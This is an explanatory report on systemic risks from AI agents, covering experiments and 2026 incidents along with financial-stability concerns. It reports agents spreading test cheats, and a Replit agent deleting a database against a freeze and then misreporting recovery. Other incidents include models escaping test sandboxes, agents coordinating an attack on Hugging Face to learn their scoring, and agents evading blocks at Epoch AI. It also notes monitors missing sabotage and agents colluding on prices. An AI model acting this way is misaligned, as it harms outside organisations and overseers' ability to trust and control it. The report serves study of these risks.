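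The experiments broadly fit this. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, one trick became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, even after the model that introduced it had left. The code comments justifying the trick also became more persuasive. More capable agents should spread fewer cheats on any given task, but companies may respond by giving them harder tasks.

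### When groups resist

A warning can stop much of the spread if it comes early. In one of Vaid's experiments, a planted cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the cheat was already marked as accepted in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Clearing an agent's memory also reduced cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the first rate fell to 39% and the second stayed at 32%.

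Harmful ideas seem to spread less easily than working cheats. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested messages that urge agents to adopt a belief and pass it on. They used an automated process to find the versions that spread most easily, then planted them in teams of six coding agents. A call for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions prevented nearly all spread, and the researchers judged the risk "real but currently limited".

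Agents are more likely to continue harmful work than to start it. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 tasks. The models did harm in at most one task under normal conditions, but in 40–95% of tasks when they took over from an agent that had already begun something prohibited. They did harm less often than this when the researchers asked for it outright. A modified model had produced the earlier agent's work, so the figures measure how agents respond to such work, not how often they would encounter it.

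Conformity can also hold a group in place, for better or worse. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents in groups of 50 what the others thought about two opposing opinions and asked them to choose. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always followed the formula

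*P* = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and 45 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, so *m* is −0.8. If *h* is 0.1, each agent has a 94% chance of choosing the second opinion. That is more than the 90% who already hold it, so the majority survives even though every agent leans slightly toward the first. If *h* is 0.4, the chance falls to 83%, which is below 90%, and the group drifts back to the first opinion.

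De Marzo and colleagues observed both outcomes. Groups running Gemma 3 27B always came back to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels. On a question about gender, when 45 of the 50 agents started with an opinion the group would otherwise have rejected, the group nearly always kept it. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents can permanently change a group's opinion, but in their main example they added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The agents also had no memory and nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence of a mechanism than of how agents would behave at work.

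### Markets run by agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents act for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 buying agents look for a restaurant or contractor that meets their customers' needs at the lowest price, while 300 selling agents answer questions and make offers.

The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool gave them the three best matches. They did worse with an ordinary text search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

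Part of the reason may be that buying agents rarely waited to compare offers. They chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. Every model had this bias, so using a variety of models wouldn't remove it. In a real market, the bias would reward sellers more for replying quickly than for offering good value.

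Models varied much more in how well they resisted dishonest sellers. Fake awards and hidden instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hidden instructions often diverted all the payments made by weaker models, including GPT-4o.

These failures cost customers money, but they didn't stop the market from working. The agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases, whereas a real customer who kept getting bad deals might change sellers or stop using the agent.

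In a pricing game described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight selling agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Pricing software may have produced this kind of collusion at German petrol stations, although the identical costs in the game made it easier.

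### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a website where agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts announced a new religion or declared humanity obsolete, and many commentators took them as signs that agents were organising themselves.

People were responsible for much of this activity. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. People could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let them post directly as any agent, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop.

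*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), by a researcher at Tsinghua University, uses the timing of agents' posts to estimate how many acted on their own. The agents' software activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting without human intervention should post fairly regularly. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Four gaps of four hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. On this measure, 15% of agents were autonomous, 55% were human-influenced and 30% were unclear. None of the six best-known phenomena, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

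These percentages are rough. Li could classify only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents, because the rest had fewer than five posts, and irregular timing doesn't prove that a person intervened. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether human-influenced or autonomous agents returned first.

Li also found that four accounts, apparently run by automated scripts, wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all on a single day. That share may not hold for the whole site, since Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 2.2 million comments from the first 12 days, about five times as many as Li had.

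The agents mostly didn't hold conversations that could have spread ideas. In Li's data, 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of the first agent's posts only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. Brach and colleagues found that two-thirds of posts were neutral in tone and that anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts. But *MoltNet* (2026), which tracked 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards and enforced the norms of their communities.

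Moltbook is therefore some evidence that a large population of agents can interact without a cascade, but weak evidence about agents that depend on each other's work, because a Moltbook agent could ignore nearly everything it read. The site also exposed its users to other risks. Agents published passwords and access keys, and half of all posts received their first comment within about 34 seconds, which leaves people little time to remove anything dangerous.

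### From the laboratory to real work

Most experiments use many copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, which makes agents behave more alike than they would in practice. In one Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each contacted it up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs in. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. No agent was hostile, but together they made the system almost useless. Anthropic expects real agents to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models. They may still share many mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found with models from different companies.

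Experiments also tend to leave out the institutions that restrain people. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon mistook one another's work for sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, locked rival accounts and disguised malicious code as someone else's. In a well-run company, a manager would probably have noticed the conflicting orders. Agents from different companies may have no common manager, and Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. The experiment is therefore a better guide to agents that meet on the open internet than to agents within a single company.

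Results can also go out of date within months. When Anthropic ran this conflict with Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. In a test where four agents had to combine facts that only some of them knew, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for other models. But more capable agents aren't always gentler, as the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

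Vaid's incentives are also artificial, because the faulty tests left agents no honest way to pass. Most real tasks have an honest solution, which by Hu and colleagues' reasoning should slow the spread of cheats. But real agents may work for much longer and share records with far more agents, which could speed it up. A company could use Vaid's method to measure how readily cheats spread among its own agents, by planting a harmless violation in a copy of their shared records and counting how many agents repeat it.

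## Have agents already caused systemic harm?

No incident known by early December 2026 amounts to systemic harm caused by agents. Agents have deleted working databases, broken into companies they had no connection to, and joined other agents' attacks in the hundreds, but no market, network or essential service is known to have stopped working as a result. To judge how close an incident came to systemic harm, it helps to ask whether an agent caused it, whether it crossed from one organisation to others, whether it spread or struck many victims at once, and whether people stopped it in time.

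The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a useful comparison for the scale of systemic harm, although it involved no agents. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update disabled 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for the devices that had already installed it.

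| Incident | Agent caused it? | Crossed organisations? | Spread or struck many? | Stopped in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database, July 2025 | Yes | No | No | No, but the owner recovered the data |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta models enter companies' systems during tests, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Slightly: 15 systems in one case | No, though some models stopped by themselves |
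| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | About 700 agents, one main victim | No |
| Agents target a public software project in a British government test, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | About 40 agents, one target | Partly |
| Attacks with AI hacking tools, autumn 2026 | People directed them | Yes | Many victims | Not always |
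| American outages, 11–17 November 2026 | No evidence of it | Several organisations failed, apparently separately | No evidence of it | No |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No | Yes | 8.5 million devices | No |

In March 2026, Stein judged that structural risks were mostly theoretical. That is still true for whole markets and services, but the attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can draw one another into harmful behaviour outside the laboratory.

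### Deletions and stray tests

The best-known deletion happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. The damage stayed inside one company. There is no public record of a shared fault making agents at many companies delete data at about the same time.

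In 2026 agents also harmed organisations that had never deployed them. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and deleted some of its records. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database. Of the four incidents, the malicious package came closest to a cascade, because many organisations rely on the library that distributed it.

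The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so people had time to intervene, but nobody noticed. Anthropic later tested whether its automated checks would have caught the incidents. The checks built into Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Some newer monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can therefore repeat the agent's mistakes.

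Google and Meta had similar incidents. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 and stopped each time, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. A Meta model hacked one other company, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Irregular, a contractor, ran the exercises involving all three developers' models and attributes the incidents to the same issue. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise that matched a real web domain. The models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but targeted the real domain in a handful.

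One contractor's errors sent models from three competing developers into other companies' systems. This is a small but real case of correlated failure, and the variety of models did not prevent it because they all shared the same test environment.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's own test went wrong. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some of the models' safeguards. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

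The institute ended every run within an hour of its first security alert, although the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier. It found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance, not any technical barrier. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code and passed it on to everyone who used the software.

How likely this is depends heavily on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Only selected organisations can use Mythos 5. If thousands of companies adopted a model with the same tendency, they would share the weakness, though ordinary customers would have the safeguards that the institute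 had removed.

### Many agents, one target

The largest group of agents known to have misbehaved together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had accidentally received impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

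While the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined it, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical. Their situation and their contact with each other both seem to have contributed. The impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to cheat, and they found a plan on the board, much as cheating spread through shared records in Vaid's laboratory teams. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

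Nobody stopped the attack while it was growing. It subsided on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators. By then it had produced little that helped the agents cheat. The attack went undetected for more than a week, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*.

According to OpenAI, this was the most severe event it had seen, but hundreds of agents attacked a single company, whereas in the CrowdStrike outage one fault hit millions of machines. The damage could have spread if the agents had tampered with files that other developers download from Hugging Face. Their access made this possible, but they were mainly after information about their test and are not known to have tried it.

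Other activity by OpenAI's agents was widespread but did little harm. Between May and July 2026, they used at least ten outside websites to leave messages for one another, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). They made more than 15,000 edits on one German wiki. The agents spammed these sites but did not break into them. A systemic failure would have to be as widespread as this activity and as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

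The October 2026 incident at Epoch AI was smaller, and its target noticed quickly. Trajectory Labs, a research company, had given agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them not to give up. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, but obtained no private data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that on 20 October about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a decoy that Epoch had set up. Each agent averaged only about five requests a minute, but the total was more than three a second. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch has not confirmed.

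Stopping the agents was harder than spotting them. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. They also got around further blocks. Epoch then agreed to take part in more tests, so it had consented to the later traffic to its site.

Most of these incidents came from tests in which agents were told to hack something, had safeguards removed or faced a task they couldn't complete, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. They are better evidence of what agents can do when they can't reach a goal and have an open connection. Businesses also sometimes give agents impossible tasks accidentally.

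### Attacks by people who use agents

An agent can cause harm even when it works as its user intends, if that user is a criminal or a spy. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against technology companies and government agencies, with people doing as little as 10–20% of the work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025).

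Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026, with intrusions and disruption at organisations in several sectors. Attackers combine cheap AI models with software designed for testing defences, some of it free. They mostly exploit old weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords, but the centre warns that flaws which might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

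Figures from Japan suggest the rise may be steep. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose about eightfold, but it is uncertain how many of the breaches involved AI.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Recent attacks hit an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database shared by police forces, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Officials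 suspect hackers affiliated with China of using an AI tool called Artex, but US agencies haven't confirmed this publicly, China denies it, and the extent of the intrusions is unclear.

Whether misuse on this scale counts as systemic depends on its effects. Under the G20 guidance, the failure of a payment network would qualify whether criminals or a software error caused it. The British centre reports that attacks made some services unavailable, but there is no sign that they stopped a whole sector from working.

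Misuse could still become systemic in two ways. Attackers who use the same tools will find the same weaknesses, so they could hit many organisations within a short time. They could also overwhelm the people who help victims recover. In the year to August 2026, before the recent rise, the British centre received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 of them, nearly one a day, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. If that rate rose eightfold, as breach reports did in Japan, the centre would have about seven new cases a day, and some victims would probably wait longer for help.

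Because these attacks are fast, the FBI wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically but have a person approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

For the timing of systemic risk, the main difference between misuse and accidents is that misuse doesn't depend on how many companies deploy agents, since attackers can use agents against a bank that has never used one itself.

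### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults, as Skinner reports, although the Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident. Some people suspected an attack or a runaway AI because there were so many failures in one week. The government and the companies found no evidence of a common cause, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), and Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its own outages.

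AI played an indirect part in at least one case, the National Security Agency's outage. AI tools have been finding large numbers of security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to repair them before attackers use them. Hasty repairs can cause new faults, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such work for the outage.

The outages are therefore weak evidence about agents, but they illustrate a risk from repairs. CrowdStrike's failure also began with a security update that reached customers too quickly. If thousands of organisations rushed to install the same faulty repair, they could all fail together, even if the AI that found the original flaw had worked perfectly. The grounding of flights also shows that one fault in a critical place can stop a national service without spreading to any other organisation.

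### How much goes unreported

Several of the 2026 incidents became public only months later. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records, and disclosed it in September. Google's intrusions happened in May and became public in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. The country's prime minister announced the intrusion on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

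Outsiders often found the evidence first. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI behaviour, uncovered attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack American government websites before OpenAI knew of them, according to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced unauthorised agent activity back to at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest case then known. Willison notes that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI's agents when it searched for them. Some entries in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* have no known model or operator, so nobody can notify the company responsible.

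Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, including many from testing and training, and found no other incident of similar severity. The scan did not cover what customers' agents do on customers' own systems. OpenAI has promised a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its agents, but this would help only with incidents that OpenAI detects.

Surveys suggest that minor incidents inside companies are common. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a poll of 202 technology and security leaders. In the poll, 65% had seen agents act out of scope, 29% reported a measurable effect on their organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Only 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

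The percentages are probably too high for business as a whole. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates conducted the poll for Cequence Security, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and 46% of respondents' organisations were already scaling agents across several departments. "Out of scope" could also mean anything from opening the wrong file to deleting a database. The results don't show whether agents at different companies failed at the same time or for the same reason, so even an accurate 65% would be weak evidence about systemic risk.

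A failure as large as CrowdStrike's would be hard to keep secret, so under-reporting barely weakens the conclusion that agents haven't caused one. Under-reporting could more easily hide near misses, or an agent's part in an outage that a company attributed to something else. Some companies might not know of such cases themselves, since just over 46% of the companies polled could not easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

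## Why do financial regulators already treat agents as a systemic concern?

Financial regulators try to supervise risks before they cause a disaster. Agents could do unusual damage in finance because money moves within seconds, and a bank can fail in a day if its customers lose confidence. Officials also have a precedent. Automated trading had taken over much of the American share market by May 2010, when it helped turn one large sale into a crash. Their warnings about AI also cover debt and cyberattacks, so only some of them concern agents.

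### How agents could speed up a bank run

A bank can't repay all its depositors at once, and it pays withdrawals in the order they arrive. Customers who think others are about to withdraw therefore have good reason to withdraw first, so even a sound bank can fail if enough people expect it to.

Banks get some protection from customers being slow to move their money. Many people leave savings for years in accounts that pay little interest, and even a worried customer has to hear the news, decide what to do and log in. Agents that manage customers' spare cash could remove these delays. They can monitor the news, share prices and rival banks' interest rates all day. If they run on similar models, they may all move money at the same sign of trouble, before the bank's managers have met to discuss it.

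Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of such runs in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr said that if many customers used similar agents, runs could unfold within minutes, leaving banks and regulators too little time to respond.

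Faster withdrawals can leave a bank short of cash even if the total withdrawn stays the same. A bank with $100 billion in deposits might have $10 billion in ready cash and be able to borrow another $25 billion from the central bank. Arranging the loan takes a day. If customers withdraw $30 billion over three days, the bank can pay the first $10 billion in cash and the rest from the loan. If agents withdraw the same amount in ten minutes, the cash runs out in less than four minutes, before the loan arrives. Agents that managed only a tenth of the deposits could withdraw all the bank's cash.

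Bank runs had sped up before agents were involved. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it that morning. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* notes that smartphone banking and social media had sped up the withdrawals, and that agents would remove the remaining delay from human reaction time. But the bank had also lost heavily on its bonds, so its customers were reacting to more than a rumour.

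Agents might also move deposits when nobody fears a bank failure. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most small savers have no reason to flee a weak bank, but they can still gain by moving to one that pays more interest. Suppose a bank pays 1% on $50 billion of deposits while its rivals pay 4%. If agents forced it to match its rivals' rate, it would pay an extra $1.5 billion a year. That could weaken the bank over months and make a later run more likely.

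A run can also harm people who never had money in the failing institution. In *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, Cook (2025), another Federal Reserve governor, traces how this happened after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Its failure caused losses at a money market fund, a type of investment that many customers considered as safe as cash, and investors rushed to withdraw from such funds. The funds then bought less of the short-term debt that car finance companies relied on. With less credit available, car sales collapsed, and unemployment in Michigan, the centre of the American car industry, rose above 14% in 2009.

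### When similar models sell together

Herding, in which many investors buy or sell the same things at the same time, could do similar damage to share prices. Suppose a false report about a company leads some funds' agents to sell its shares, and the price falls by 2%. Other agents have instructions to reduce risk when prices fall, so they sell too. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, the total fall is 4%. If more funds adopt such agents and the 0.5% becomes 0.8%, the total is 10%. The calculation is the same as for a cascade of failures, with 0.5 or 0.8 in place of *R*.

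In practice, investors who think the shares have become cheap would buy some, which would limit the fall. Herding is therefore most dangerous when these investors use the same models as the sellers, or when their programs have stopped trading. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr warned that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could react similarly to news, and that a shared flaw or manipulated data could then disrupt whole markets.

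Some experimental evidence supports this. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a study in which Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share, varying details such as its recent price movements and analysts' opinions. The more capable a model was, the less its valuations changed with these details. A portfolio built on a model's advice also remained riskier than it should have been, however many shares it contained, much as adding agents doesn't average out correlated failures.

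Klement infers that investors will act alike even if they use different models, because the models learn from the same data. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, since it measured correlations between one model's answers to different scenarios. But it does suggest that giving each investor's copy of a model slightly different information may produce less variety than one would hope.

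### The flash crash of May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 index of large companies. The company had set the program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

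Much of the buying came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another, which raised the trading volume and led the program to sell faster. Hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 of them but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

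At 2:45:28 an automatic rule on the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Prices of individual shares moved more erratically for a few minutes, partly because many firms' systems had stopped trading in response to the sharp price moves. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their recent values, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, before recovering most of the loss within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

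By most estimates, high-frequency firms already handled more than half of American share trading. In January 2010, four months before the flash crash, the SEC had asked for public comments on their role. The market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of 1987, didn't trigger because they required a fall of at least 10%.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for large companies' shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. Later rules set price limits for nearly all shares and lowered the market-wide fall that first triggers a halt to 7%. The market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and trading resumed each time. Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 trading halted nearly 1,300 separate times, and traders struggled to value funds whose shares had stopped trading.

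The flash crash showed that years of ordinary trading had not revealed how automated systems would behave under stress, which is a good reason to study such systems before most firms depend on them. The crash is a poor guide to how much harm to expect, though, because prices recovered quickly, no major bank failed, and the new rules probably made a repeat less likely.

### What simulated investors did

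Two later studies examined programs that learn or reason for themselves. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated AI investors who each chose whether to keep their shares in a fund or redeem them for cash. When the fund's investments were very weak, it failed whatever the investors did. When the investments were strong enough, the fund could survive even if everyone redeemed. In between, it survived only if enough investors stayed.

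Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method that the researchers chose to represent trading algorithms. These investors all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which learners avoid an option that once turned out badly, even when it is safe.

A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of what each choice is worth and updates it after each result:

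new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (payoff − old estimate)

Here *α* sets how much weight the latest result gets. Suppose staying in a fund pays 1.2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.08, while redeeming always pays 1. A program with an accurate estimate of 1.08 stays. If *α* is 0.2 and the fund then fails once, the estimate falls to 0.86, so the program starts redeeming. It then gets no new results from staying, so the estimate is never corrected unless the program occasionally experiments.

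Investors run by large language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. When its strength was in the middle range, identical models with the same instructions chose differently because they predicted different behavior from the others. Two predictions were reasonable, and the instructions gave no basis for choosing between them. When each investor received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the language-model investors' predictions became more alike and they took the same action, while the Q-learning investors barely responded.

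These results complicate the fear of herding, because identical language models didn't always act alike. That variation could soften a run but also make it harder for a bank to predict. The models coordinated better when given separate information, which helps the fund only if they all stay. The simulation covers one invented fund, and its language-model investors didn't learn from repeated gains and losses, as real agents with a memory might. Anand and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, so the results are not the European Central Bank's official view.

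*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), a working paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes simulations in which Q-learning programs traded on private information about a share's true value. Traders with such information earn the most as a group by trading in small amounts, because heavy trading moves the price towards the true value and removes the chance to profit. Competition normally prevents this, since any trader can trade more and take the profit that the others leave. Yet the programs kept their trades small without communicating, and earned more than they would have under competition.

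The trading programs came to collude in two ways. When random trading by others was limited, each program learned to trade heavily after a price movement that suggested a rival had stopped colluding, which made it unprofitable to stop. When random trading was heavy, the programs overreacted to losses from trading heavily and gave it up, much as Q-learning investors gave up on a sound fund. A regulator looking for agreements or threats would not find them in the second case, because that kind of collusion requires no strategy.

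Anand and colleagues point out that the programs all gain from collusion, whereas they all lose in a fund run. Collusion does harm by making trading more expensive for others and prices less informative, but a market can keep working for years despite it. This evidence also comes from a simulation, unlike the evidence from German petrol stations, so it doesn't show that trading firms' programs collude today.

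### What officials have said

Barr's warnings have become more specific. In February 2025, InvestmentNews reported, he warned of herding and of agents that "converge on strategies to maximize returns through coordinated market manipulation". In his Milan speech, which he described as his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year, he said large banks were already finding agents trying to act in customers' accounts. The banks couldn't confirm that the agents were genuine or that the customers had agreed. Barr wants banks to authenticate agents strictly, verify consent for each action and set technical limits on what agents can do. He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve's board, and he didn't name the banks or say how many cases there were.

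Cook was more even-handed a year earlier, calling generative AI in trading a longer-term issue that could both increase and decrease stability. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the further possibility that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely.

In the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. In *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, Schroeder (2026) lists their reasons as cyberattacks, complicated borrowing to pay for AI, and the chance that disappointing profits would set off a fall in share prices, none of which requires anyone to give an agent control of money.

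The survey also had only 23 respondents, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), so 87% means 20 people. The spring round had 20, so 50% means ten. Respondents in that round were asked which shocks would do the most harm over the following 12 to 18 months "if realized", according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026), so their answers reflect how bad they thought a shock would be more than how likely. The Federal Reserve cautioned in an earlier edition that the answers are the views of the respondents, who work at banks, investment funds and similar firms, and not its own. However, the November report separately mentions that similar trading models could act together and make prices swing more during periods of stress.

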